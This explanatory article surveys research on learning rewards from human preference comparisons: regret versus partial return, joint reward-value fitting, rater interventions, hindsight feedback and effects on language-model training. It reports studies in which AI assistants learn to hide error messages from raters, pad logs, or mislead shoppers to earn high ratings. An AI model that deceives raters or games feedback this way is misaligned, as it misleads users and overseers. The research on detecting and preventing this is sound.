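In every cell, the highest of the rater's numbers is 0. If these numbers were the rewards, they would also be the optimal advantages in the real corridor. A learner that assumes regret can therefore fit this rater's answers perfectly, and the engineer can't detect a mistake from the fit. An agent trained on the result still walks to the goal from cells 3 and 4. From cell 2 it may go either way. From cell 1 it walks to the left-hand wall and pushes against it forever, because each push earns 0 and walking to the goal would earn a total of −2.

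### Learning two functions at once

Marklund and Van Roy's learner scores a segment by

$$u(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\hat r(s_t,a_t)+\hat V(s_T)$$

and puts the scores into the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss is the usual one, but training now adjusts two functions. $\hat V$ does not have to be the value that follows from $\hat r$ and the real world. It can take whatever numbers best fit the answers, so it has room for the rater's mistakes. When training ends, the engineer keeps $\hat r$ and trains a policy on it.

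The learner can infer the rater's goals even when the rater's forecast is wrong, by comparing clips that end in the same state. In one clip, the walker pushes once against the wall at cell 0, and in the other it pushes twice. Both clips end in cell 0, so the rater adds the same value to each, whether that is −1 because they believe in a second exit or −5 because they don't. Either way, they prefer the single push 73 per cent of the time, so the learner can infer that each push has a reward of −1. It can then use clips that end in different states to infer what the rater expects from each state.

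Clips of one step can't separate the two functions in the corridor. An action there settles where the walker ends up, so the learner could take a cell's value out of $\hat V$ and add it to the reward for stepping into that cell, and every score would stay the same. The learned reward would then be an action value, which builds up around loops. In longer clips, this exchange changes the scores, because a reward counts every time the walker enters a cell but a value counts only once, at the end. (The goal is an exception, since no walker passes through it. To settle the reward for reaching it, the learner also needs clips that start after the task is over.)

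### The alignment theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that the reward half of the fit can be trusted if two axioms hold. The axioms concern one person's two sets of preferences. The first, written $\succeq$, ranks *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over endless futures. These preferences reflect what the person wants, but nobody can collect them, since a rater can't watch an endless future. The second, written $\succeq_{\partial}$, ranks segments, which a rater can watch.

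A reward function $r$ *expresses* the preferences between lotteries if

$$\ell_1\succeq\ell_2\iff\lim_{\gamma\to 1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\ell_1}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\ell_2}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big)\ge 0$$

The first axiom says that some reward function does this. The second connects the two sets of preferences. It says that there is a policy $\pi$ and a rule $P$ for how the world responds to actions such that, for any two segments,

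$$\sigma_1\succeq_{\partial}\sigma_2\iff L_{\pi,P}(\sigma_1)\succeq L_{\pi,P}(\sigma_2)$$

Here $L_{\pi,P}(\sigma)$ is the lottery that starts with the segment and continues according to $\pi$ and $P$. The rater imagines how each segment would continue and prefers the one with the better imagined future. $\pi$ and $P$ need not be true.

The theorem has two parts. Write $u_{r,V}(\sigma)$ for a segment's bootstrapped return when $r$ supplies the rewards and $V$ supplies the value of the last state. If both axioms hold, some pair $(r,V)$ reproduces the rater's ranking of segments:

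$$\sigma_1\succeq_{\partial}\sigma_2\iff u_{r,V}(\sigma_1)\ge u_{r,V}(\sigma_2)$$

For every pair that fits, $r$ expresses what the rater wants. The learner can use any of these pairs because their rewards are equivalent. In the proof, the rater's beliefs affect $r$ only through the average reward per step that the rater expects in the long run. This constant is subtracted from every reward, so it doesn't change the ranking of endless futures.

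It is a constant only if the rater expects the same long-run behaviour wherever a segment ends. The theorem therefore requires that, in the future the rater imagines, the long-run share of time spent in each state does not depend on the starting point. It does not cover a rater who thinks one clip leaves the robot trapped in a pit forever while the other lets it return to the treasure again and again.

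The proof also doesn't rely on raters' mistakes to reveal how large the rewards are. If rewards are scaled so that the worst step is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, ten repetitions of a step worth 0.7 beat a clip of six best steps and four worst ones, but lose to a clip of eight best and two worst. These comparisons place the step's reward between 0.6 and 0.8, and longer clips can narrow that range. The mixtures of best and worst steps replace the gambles that revealed reward sizes earlier. But the proof allows clips that combine any states and actions, including sequences that could never happen. If raters see only possible sequences, the learner may again need their mistakes, the helpful noise that Knox and colleagues called a crutch.

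### Two raters with one goal

To test the method, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two raters who want a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid and stay there. The reward is 1 in that corner and 0 elsewhere. Both raters think the robot makes progress towards the corner on 90 per cent of its steps and stays put on the rest. The second rater also believes the robot can pass through an outer wall and come out on the opposite side.

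As a result, the first rater expects the robot to take about nine steps to reach the goal from the bottom left corner, while the second expects about two. Each step spent away from the goal forgoes a reward of 1, so the corner's value is lower than the goal's by about nine for the first rater and about two for the second.

The clips were random walks of length 3, and the raters answered with Bradley–Terry noise. Marklund and Van Roy made the problem harder by removing all pairs that ended in the same state. With about 15,000 comparisons from either rater, the root mean squared error in the learned rewards fell to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The learner recovered the same reward function from both raters, even though they gave different answers.

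Fifteen thousand comparisons is a lot for 25 rewards and 25 values. Contractors in the 2017 experiments needed three to five seconds per pair, so answering them all at that rate would take 12 to 21 hours. Learning was even slower when Marklund and Van Roy multiplied the first rater's values by 2, 4 or 8 and generated new answers.

The shape of the Bradley–Terry formula explains the slowdown. If the last states of two clips differ in value by 5, the rater picks the clip with the better ending 99.3 per cent of the time. An extra reward of 1 in that clip raises the figure to 99.8 per cent, a change that takes thousands of answers to detect. If both clips end in the same state, the same extra reward raises the chance of picking the clip that contains it from 50 to 73 per cent. Learning was faster when all the clips ended in one state, especially when the values were large.

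A designer who can choose the pairs should therefore need far fewer than 15,000 answers. Pairs that end in exactly the same position are easy to arrange on a grid but rare in recordings of a real robot. Another way to remove the rater's forecast is to wait until the rater knows the consequences.

### When rater and learner do not match

The learner may also be wrong about how the rater judges. Marklund and Van Roy worked out which combinations of the rater's actual way of judging and the learner's assumption about it still give a reward function that ranks behaviour as the rater would, if the learner has unlimited answers from the rater. In the two rows on regret, the learner knows how the world really works.

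| How the rater judges | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with incorrect beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return, with any beliefs | No | No | Yes |

The learner that fits both functions can handle a rater who uses partial return because it can set $\hat V$ to zero everywhere, which the learner that assumes regret cannot do. Suppose a machine can be in a good state or a bad one. In the good state, staying gives a reward slightly below zero and moving to the bad state gives a reward of zero. In the bad state, every step gives a reward of $-1$. The machine should stay in the good state, but a rater who compares single steps by partial return slightly prefers the move. A learner that assumes regret infers from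 this preference that moving is the better decision, so its machine moves to the bad state.

Knox and colleagues showed that treating the advantage as a reward is harmless when a rater judges by regret with correct beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy extend the result to the advantage under *any* policy. If the rater in the corridor measures each step against the coin-tosser, a direct walk from cell 2 to the goal scores 21, and one that first steps back to cell 1 scores 19. The true returns are −3 and −5, which also differ by 2. A learner that assumes regret would have to know which policy the rater has in mind.

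A rater who uses bootstrapped return can mislead a learner that assumes partial return, even when the rater's forecasts are right. Suppose one action earns 0 and another earns 0.5, but the clip showing the first happens to end in a state worth 1 and the clip showing the second in a state worth −1. The rater prefers the first clip 82 per cent of the time. If this pair appears often enough in the data, the learner gives the first action the higher reward, so the learned rewards depend on which pairs the rater sees.

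No learner in the table succeeds when the rater judges by regret with incorrect beliefs, but this result depends on what the rater looks at. Marklund and Van Roy's analysis assumes that the rater grades an action by where they *believe* it leads. A rater who compares the first frame with the last is judging by deterministic regret. They can see that a push against the wall did not move the walker, so they give it −1 instead of 0.

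A segment's score is then its partial return plus $V(s_T)-V(s_0)$, with the rater's false values for $V$. This is potential shaping, so the false values do no harm as long as a finished task has a value of 0. An agent in cell 1 of the corridor would lose 2 by walking to the goal and 1 for every push against the wall, so it would walk to the goal. The joint fit should also work for raters like those in the delivery study, who subtracted about half of the starting value. The learned reward would include that half as shaping, and $\hat V$ would account for the rest of the forecast. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a separate term for the starting state, which would cover such raters directly.

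### What real raters might do differently

The simulated raters don't learn from what they watch. In random walks on a 5-by-5 grid, a fifth of all moves run into an outer wall, and the robot stays where it is. Over 15,000 comparisons, the second rater would see this happen at least 12,000 times and still believe that robots pass through walls. A person would change their mind much sooner, and then a single $\hat V$ could not describe both the early and the late answers. Pairs that end in the same state would be unaffected, because the value of that state cancels, whatever the rater believes it to be at the time. Marklund and Van Roy suggest, as future work, modelling a rater who is unsure how the world works and updates while watching.

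The method also requires that the clips show the rater what matters and that the learner records it. In his 2025 notes, Van Roy points out that people may track a different state from the one the learner uses. For example, a rater watching the delivery van might care how long the customer has been waiting. A reward function that depends only on the van's position can't represent this preference, even if it fits the rater's answers well.

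Researchers outside the group that ran the delivery study have also found evidence in people that false beliefs affect comparisons. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) report a randomised trial with 211 people. They taught participants how a grid world worked, then used written instructions to change their beliefs about it. The change in belief helped to explain the change in feedback for pairwise comparisons, corrections to a robot's path and decisions to switch the robot off. Changing beliefs should not have had this effect on people who only added up the rewards in each clip.

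The trial doesn't show whether fitting two functions would recover the participants' goals. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have tried the method on human answers.

### Estimating what the rater believes

A learner can try to infer how the person thinks the world responds to actions, instead of allowing for any forecast the person might make. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) did this in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* for people who demonstrate a task instead of comparing clips. Their method learns the person's mistaken picture of the world from behaviour whose goal is known, then uses it to interpret demonstrations whose goal is unknown. In simulations, it recovered accurate rewards from misguided demonstrations, while a standard method did not.

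*What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) addresses the harder case where neither the rater's goal nor the rater's belief is known. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner gets stuck on hardwood floors, but its owner doesn't know this and gives it a low rating for avoiding the living room. A learner may conclude that the owner dislikes clean carpets elsewhere.

Their raters score one piece of behaviour at a time. The rater imagines how the robot ought to act, given the rater's goal and beliefs, and rates the robot by how closely it matches. With $m$ for the highest possible rating and $\tilde\pi$ for the policy in the rater's mind, the expected rating is

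$$m\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\tilde\pi(a_i\,|\,s_i)\Big)^{1/n}$$

If that policy takes the robot's first action 90 per cent of the time and its second 10 per cent, the robot gets 30 per cent of full marks. This score is closer to regret than to bootstrapped return, because it depends on where the rater thinks the actions lead. The learner starts with a rough prior over both the reward and the rater's belief, then adjusts them together to fit the ratings.

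On a simulated 7-by-7 grid, Gong and Zhang gave the rater the false belief that "up" and "down" were swapped. The rewards their method learned were at a distance of 12.2 from the true ones. When they ran the same method but assumed the rater's beliefs were correct, the distance was 26.7, and the learned rewards pointed the opposite way.

They also ran a small study with people, in which a robot fetched coffee in the rain. It could carry an umbrella and risk spilling the coffee, or go without one and get wet. One group saw a humanoid robot and another saw a wheeled one, with 12 usable participants in each. People thought the humanoid was more likely to spill the coffee, although Gong and Zhang had made it the less likely of the two to spill. People also said they cared more about the humanoid getting wet. The method inferred this difference in concern from the ratings, while the version that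 assumed people's beliefs were correct inferred the reverse.

Twenty-four people and one reversed ordering are weak evidence. Gong and Zhang concede that many combinations of goal and belief can explain the same ratings, and they use priors to select one. Marklund and Van Roy avoid some of this difficulty because their rater sees and responds to outcomes, but they also have to assume how the rater turns goals and beliefs into a choice.

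### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater can also be wrong about the past. In a 2017 experiment, people watching a simulated robot hand sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Comparing clips with the same ending doesn't solve this problem, because two clips can look the same to the rater even though different things happened in them.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study raters who see only some of the evidence. Their rater compares complete runs by total reward, so there is no future to forecast. But the rater has to guess what happened from observations $o$, and the Bradley–Terry score becomes the average return $G$ over all the runs that the rater thinks possible:

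$$u(o)=\mathbb{E}\big[G\,\big|\,o\big]$$

A learner that ignores the rater's expectations learns how good each run looks to the rater. Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that installs software while the rater reads a log. The assistant can hide error messages, so an empty log could mean either a hidden failure or no attempt. Suppose a success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0, and installations succeed half the time. An honest assistant averages 0.5, and one that hides errors averages 0. If the rater thinks an empty log has only a 20 per cent chance of being a hidden failure, they score it at −1.2. The assistant that hides errors then appears to average 2.4, so training favours it. The incentive to hide errors disappears only if the rater puts that chance at 83 per cent or more.

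In what Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*, a policy looks better because it increases how much the rater overestimates it. In *overjustification*, a policy gives up real reward to stop the rater from underestimating it. In their example of overjustification, the log is silent when an installation succeeds, and a suspicious rater assumes that nothing happened, so the assistant learns to print long progress reports that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that if the log is a fixed function of what happened, and no truly best policy is also a best-looking one, then every best-looking policy has at least one of these faults.

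Knowing the rater's beliefs helps, but it is not always enough. In four small tests with a simulated rater, a learner that ignored the gaps in what the rater saw never chose the best action, while one that allowed for them chose it in three. In the fourth test, the assistant still hid its errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so the rater's answers reveal only an average of how the rater values the two cases. A reward function can therefore fit the answers perfectly while giving an enormous reward for success with the messages switched off. This ambiguity is more serious than the one from potential shaping because it can change the optimal policy.

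Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no such gap, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return. But an engineer would still have to write down how likely the rater thinks each possible run is, which is unrealistic for anything larger than these examples.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, try to make this more manageable by assuming that people think in terms of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball, and judge behaviour by adding up the features they believe are present. If the engineer knows that the rater thought the hand had grasped the ball, the learner can attribute the approval to grasping rather than hovering nearby. The learner can then fully recover the rater's goals if the rater's beliefs across all the observations vary enough to tell every possible combination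 of features apart.

Nobody has a list of the features that people use, but Lang and Forré show that a broader set is enough if a linear map can translate it into those features in a way that is consistent with the rater's beliefs. They suggest taking this set from the internal representations of a large AI model. The proposal is still theoretical, and it assumes that the model represents the rater's beliefs, including the mistaken ones.

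## Changing what raters see and are asked

Modelling a rater's beliefs makes the learner's formula more complicated. A designer can instead keep the formula simple and bring the rater's answers closer to it, as happens to a small extent when every pair ends in the same state. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested how much they could shift raters' answers this way, in a study posted in January 2025 and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. They showed raters numbers on screen, trained them to use a rule, and reworded the question.

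### Numbers, lessons and questions

As in the original delivery study, every rater first learned the task and its rewards. In the experiment with numbers on the screen, raters were not told to use them. In the first round, 39 people on Mechanical Turk saw each clip's partial return, 43 saw its regret, labelled "opportunity cost", and 42 saw only the clips. A second round, with different pairs, added 25, 22 and 8 people to these groups, respectively.

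The training experiment had ten people per group, recruited through Prolific. One group learned to calculate the "score so far", which is partial return. Another learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which is partial return plus the value of the last state. Both clips in a pair started in the same cell, so ranking them by this sum gives the same order as ranking them by regret. The trainees practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on the last 12. They then compared 50 pairs, and the on-screen question named the quantity they had learned. In a follow-up, new groups of ten had the same lessons on the delivery map but then compared clips from the spaceship task, which has different rewards.

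In the experiment on wording, each group of nine people answered one of three questions: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Another experiment, with ten people per group, used the map with tunnels and replaced the question about outcomes with "Which path do you prefer to start with?", meant to draw out the change in expected return.

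The table shows how often raters picked the clip with the better score. The last column compares how often the rewards learned from each group's answers led to near-optimal behaviour with how often those learned from the control group's answers did.

| Change | Intended score | Agreement, control group | Agreement, changed group | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
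| Number on screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| New question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| New question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
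| New question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| New question, with tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

The rises of more than five points are statistically significant, and the other changes are not. But each person gave up to 50 answers, and the tests treat all answers as independent, so the results from nine or ten people are less certain than their p-values suggest. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged the last column by eye.

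The large effect of the numbers on the screen needs a correction, because the groups did not see the same mix of pairs. In the second round, one clip in each pair ended early, which usually made the pair easy to judge. Such pairs made up 21 per cent of the control group's answers but 46 per cent of the answers from people who saw partial return. Even if everyone had agreed with partial return on all of these pairs, the different mix would have raised agreement only to about 65 per cent, so the numbers on the screen must have caused some of the increase. The same calculation for regret gives 67 per cent. The mix could matter more for the learned rewards, since a learner that assumes partial return depends on such pairs, as it did in the original delivery study.

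The lack of such pairs probably explains the one clear failure in the table. People trained on partial return followed the rule much more often than the control group, but their answers produced worse rewards. Following a rule perfectly doesn't help much if the rule leaves the goal undetermined. Only 72 of the 500 pairs in that experiment had a clip that ended early. When the researchers added 50 artificial answers about clips that reach the destination early, the partial-return learner did better with every group's answers.

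Training people to use regret raised their agreement with it by less than seven points on the delivery map and not at all on the spaceship task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to fatigue. On a scale from 1 to 7, people trained on regret rated the difficulty of concentrating during the spaceship study at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for those trained on partial return. They rated their skill at the calculation lower, at 4.6 compared with 6.0. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained raters already agreed with regret about 70 per cent of the time.

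(On the spaceship task, people trained on partial return followed their rule more closely than untrained people followed regret, by 86 per cent to 73. The comparison of losses mentioned earlier gave the opposite order. Ties may be the reason. A trained rater who correctly answers "same" agrees with partial return, but the Bradley–Terry formula still charges a loss of 0.69 for the answer.)

Asking raters about decision-making did not make their answers agree more with regret on either map. Baron and Hershey's students also struggled to judge decisions apart from their results. Asking which path to start with did make the answers fit the regret model significantly better, although the researchers had intended that question for a different score.

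### Which changes could leave the laboratory

Showing raters reward or regret requires knowing the reward function, and a designer who knows it doesn't need raters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present their experiment with these displays only as a proof of concept.

Training raters requires a known reward only for the practice task. The spaceship result suggests that people can carry a habit of adding up rewards from one task to another, but the researchers had also taught participants the spaceship's rewards, so they again knew which values to add. Someone judging whether a robot has folded a shirt nicely has no given rewards to add up, and nobody can check their total.

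Rewording a question takes almost no effort, and asking about immediate outcomes raised agreement with partial return by ten points. However, the contractors in the 2018 Atari experiments had similar instructions and still favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring. A designer also has to decide which measure to steer people towards. Partial return is easy to teach but often gives too little information about the goal, while regret gives more but is tiring to calculate. A designer who wants answers based on regret may do nearly as well without trying to influence people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching people to estimate regret by intuition but have not yet tried it.

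They also suggest asking for both kinds of judgement. Judgements based on partial return show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while those based on regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake. Asking for both could help with the gamble that pays 11 or loses 10, because noisy comparisons of its results would reveal the payoffs that regret-based answers don't determine.

### Showing the consequences first

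Another approach is to show raters a longer clip so that they don't have to forecast. Suppose the walker in the corridor has just finished walk A, in cell 3. A rater who judges by bootstrapped return has to estimate the reward still to come, but if the clip continues for two more steps to the goal, the rater can add up the rewards instead. The longer clip's partial return is −4, which equals the original clip's bootstrapped return under optimal play.

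In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to chatbots that give advice. They argue that relying on a rater's forecast is especially risky when the chatbot can influence it. A customer who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a chat has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and most of what the customer knows comes from the assistant. Training on such ratings therefore rewards the assistant for raising expectations, whether or not the product meets them.

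The argument compares two estimates of how much the user will benefit:

$$\text{foresight}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\big[U(s)\big]\qquad\qquad\text{hindsight}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim w}\big[U(s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the true state of the world, such as what the television can do, and $U(s)$ is the expected benefit if the user acts as the conversation has led them to. The rater's belief after the conversation is $b$, and a separate simulator's belief is $w$. The assistant's words can change $b$, but not $w$ if the engineer keeps the conversation out of the simulator's input. The assistant then has nothing to gain by misdescribing the product, even if the simulator is sometimes wrong about it.

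The rater doesn't have to see the whole future. If rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and the rater sees $N$ steps of consequences, the rewards still out of sight can change a comparison by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, this limit is 9 with no hindsight, about 1.1 with 20 steps of hindsight and 0.05 with 50. With a discount factor of 0.99, reaching 0.05 takes about 750 steps, so the guarantee helps little when consequences are distant.

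Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. The assistant sees the price and eight features of each of three options, and the customer has to ask about them. Buying nothing has a utility of 0, and buying something that lacks the required feature has a utility of −1. The utility of a suitable purchase is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who pays $1,860 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one costs $1,438 gets a utility of 0.77.

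The assistants were small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and gave the feedback. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons. After training on immediate feedback in the shopping task, Llama-2-7B had an average satisfaction score of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average utility was −0.71, which is worse than if they had bought nothing. When the feedback came after a simulated outcome, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility was 0.18. Both results used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and direct preference optimization showed the same pattern.

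Liang and colleagues tested the assistants on 200 participants recruited through Prolific, each assigned a requirement such as 8K resolution. The assistants were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with direct preference optimization. Participants asked about features or prices, received prepared replies from one of the two assistants, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then found out whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

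| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who wanted to return the product | 64% | 23% |

People gave the two assistants almost the same rating before they knew the outcome. They apparently could not tell during the chat which assistant was misleading them, so more ratings of that kind would not have solved the problem.

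The study shows that people benefit from an assistant trained this way, but a language model gave all the training feedback, so the study did not test whether human hindsight feedback would train one equally well. In a separate check, the model's preferred store matched the majority choice of 30 people in all ten scenarios. That is encouraging, although a true agreement rate of about three quarters could also produce ten matches out of ten.

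Hindsight corrects the rater's expectations, but the learner can still treat value as reward. Suppose the rater watches walk A and the two steps that follow it. If the learner sums rewards over all four steps, the partial return assumption is now correct. If it attributes the rater's answer to the first two steps alone, it still includes the value of cell 3 in their reward, though with a better estimate of that value. This error is harmless for a chatbot that gives advice once and receives one reward, but an agent that can return to the same state would again have the problem from the three-state example.

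### What a simulated future can get wrong

In these experiments, a table of features determined whether a product was suitable, so the simulation was much easier than predicting whether someone will be glad they changed careers. With PPO, using the assistant's own model as the simulator lowered utility only from 0.18 to 0.12.

The assistant also has more influence than the argument about $b$ and $w$ suggests. It can't cause the simulator's errors, but it still affects what the customer chooses, so it can learn to steer people towards choices the simulator overrates. For example, if the simulator wrongly predicts that extended warranties always pay off, training would favour an assistant that talks people into buying them.

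An accurate outcome can still leave out information that raters need. In one example from Liang and colleagues, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models have them, at 770 and 950 dollars. An assistant trained with hindsight recommended the 950-dollar model as the only suitable option. The simulated outcome covered only the dishwasher the customer had bought, so a rater would have seen a satisfied buyer. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that reveals the full set of outcomes, which would expose the misleading recommendation, but in real life people rarely find out about the options they passed over.

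Luck causes a different problem. Suppose some advice gains the user 1 nine times out of ten and loses 100 the rest of the time, for an average of −9.1. A rater who sees one simulated outcome and compares it with doing nothing will prefer the advice nine times out of ten. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the advice then scores about 2.2 higher than doing nothing. A rater who knew the odds and judged in advance would reject it. Showing several outcomes at once, or asking how good each outcome is, would reduce the problem.

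Waiting for real consequences avoids the simulator's errors but takes time. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that a single judgement at the time of the conversation can mislead when the consequences come later, and calls for methods that follow how people's judgements change. But people are also biased when they look back, as the students in the cold-water experiment were.

### Whose preference is it?

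If a number on the screen can change so many answers, the answers may depend more on what raters are shown than on what they prefer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, in *Position*, think that ordinary feedback already has this problem. They point to decades of research in which people answered questions without having an opinion, made up preferences on the spot from cues around them, and interpreted the same question in different ways. If they are right, raters may have no settled preference for an intervention to distort or reveal.

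Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the interventions change how people use their goals to answer, but not the goals themselves. They also rule out the simpler explanation that the interventions just taught people the rewards better. In that case, one group's answers should have fitted both partial return and regret better than any other group's, but each group mainly moved towards the score it had been shown or taught. The experiments can't fully test the claim that goals stay the same, because the researchers had assigned the goal. They don't show whether weeks of practice in counting immediate rewards would change what a person wants from a robot.

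The reply works well for a rater who cares only about outcomes. Suppose the van can save one move by squeezing past a sheep, with a 10 per cent chance of hitting it, and the clip shows the van getting through. The rater prefers this clip to a detour when asked about immediate outcomes, but prefers the detour when asked about decision-making. Both answers follow from the same goal, which scores a move at −1 and a collision at −50. A learner can use either answer if it is also given the question the rater answered.

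Suppose the rater thinks it is wrong to endanger the sheep, even if it is unharmed. A reward function can express this by attaching a penalty of, say, 5 to squeezing past, and partial return would then include the penalty. But a rater who is asked about "immediate outcomes" will probably leave it out, because nothing bad happened. The learner would get consistent answers that omit part of what the rater cares about. The question about decision-making gives this rater a way to object, although it had little effect on people's judgements in the experiments.

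Hindsight feedback carries the same risk. A customer may resent being lied to even when the television turns out to be fine, but *RLHS* measures utility only by the product and its price. Seeing a good outcome could also make a rater more forgiving of the lie, if the rater notices it.

Raters can at least say whether they agree with the rule they are following. After the training experiment on the delivery map, people taught to use partial return rated their agreement with it at 4.2 on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), compared with 6.3 for those taught to use regret. When the goal is assigned, the most likely complaint is that partial return ignores what happens next. When raters have their own goals, a low score could also mean that the rule leaves out something they value in itself, and a designer would have to ask them which reason applies.

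## What the distinction means for training language models

Suppose a user types one question, a language model gives one answer, and nothing follows. The prompt is the only state and the whole answer is the only action. No reward can come later, so the answer's action value equals its reward, and its advantage is the reward minus the value of the prompt. With $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the answer,

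$$Q(x,y)=r(x,y)\qquad\qquad A(x,y)=r(x,y)-V(x)$$

The value of the prompt is the same for every answer. If three answers have rewards of 3, 1 and 0, their optimal advantages are 0, −2 and −3, so the ranking and the gaps stay the same. A rater comparing the answers therefore makes the same choices by any of these measures. The difference between the measures doesn't affect training either, because the model chooses its answer but not its prompt.

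The distinction between reward and advantage would matter to someone who compares scores across prompts. An answer with a reward of 1 has an advantage of 0 if no better answer was possible, and −2 if the best answer would have earned 3. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't determine what constant to add to all of that prompt's scores, so a learned score can be higher for one prompt than for another without the difference meaning anything.

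### When the answer is not the end

Most chats continue after a reply, and the measures can then rank replies differently. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, give the example of a question about football, which could mean either of two sports. For illustration, suppose half the people who ask mean each sport, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Asking which sport they mean loses 0.1 for the trouble it causes them, but the model then answers correctly nine times out of ten.

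| Reply | Reward now | Value of what follows | Action value | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Asks which sport | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |

A rater who judges by reward picks the immediate answer 65 per cent of the time, while one who judges by action value or advantage picks the question 57 per cent of the time.

The same problem can arise when a chat has effects after it ends. Code that a rater reads today may fail next month on data that nobody tried. Career advice can take years to prove right or wrong. An engineer could define the reward of a reply to include all its later effects, and the measures would agree again in theory. But unless raters waited to see those effects, as in hindsight feedback, they would still have to predict them, and any mistakes would end up in the learned score.

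Zhang and colleagues suspect that raters of single replies don't look far enough ahead. Annotators usually see the conversation so far and rank candidates for the next reply, so they can't easily tell how useful a question would be and may favour a complete answer that assumes too much. The researchers call this speculation and did not test it on people. If they are right, chat raters lean more towards reward than the raters in the delivery task did. That would not be surprising, because the delivery raters had learned the map, whereas a chat rater has to guess what a stranger will say next and how the model will respond.

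### Maximising the score one reply at a time

In 2023, Knox and colleagues used the difference between reward and advantage to reinterpret how companies trained chatbots, including ChatGPT, Llama 2 and DeepMind's Sparrow. The developers learned a scoring function from comparisons of single replies, then trained the chatbot to give a high-scoring reply at each turn without regard to later turns, which amounts to setting the discount factor to 0.

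If the score is a reward, ignoring later turns is an arbitrary choice, and a model trained that way would never ask which sport the user meant if asking lowered the reward for the current turn. Comparisons of one-step segments contain no information about the discount factor, so they can't be used to choose a better one. If the score is an optimal advantage, the best reply at each turn is the one with the highest score, whatever the discount factor. Only the optimal-advantage interpretation justifies the code, though the code is the same under both.

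The justification requires raters to look ahead accurately, but they don't have to judge by regret in particular. Raters compare replies to the same conversation, so action value and advantage again differ only by a constant, and either one ranks the replies correctly. If raters imagine the current chatbot continuing the conversation, choosing the highest-scoring reply will improve on that chatbot, although it may not produce the best possible one.

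The choice between action value and advantage matters again if an engineer adds up the scores over a whole conversation. Suppose the user has already said which sport they meant. Answering now has an action value of 0.9, and asking another pointless question has an action value of 0.8. A model that picks the reply with the higher score will answer. A model that treats the scores as rewards to add up can get 0.8 per question for as long as the user stays, so it never answers. With exact advantages, each pointless question scores −0.1, so the model has no reason to delay. But comparisons between replies to the same conversation determine only the difference of 0.1, so a learner could end up with either the action values or the advantages.

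For models that should plan over several turns, Knox and colleagues suggest assuming that raters judge by regret and learning an actual reward function on that basis. Such a function might carry over better to new circumstances, and it would let a model learn from the long-term results of its replies. But computing regret was already slow on the delivery map, and a conversation is far more complicated.

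### Judging a reply by what follows

Another option is to continue the conversation before scoring the reply. Zhang and colleagues did this for one further exchange. A model asked a clarifying question, simulated users with different meanings in mind replied, and a second model gave each user a final answer. A question ranked higher if more users got the answer they expected. The researchers trained models on these rankings and, as a baseline, on rankings from a reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies.

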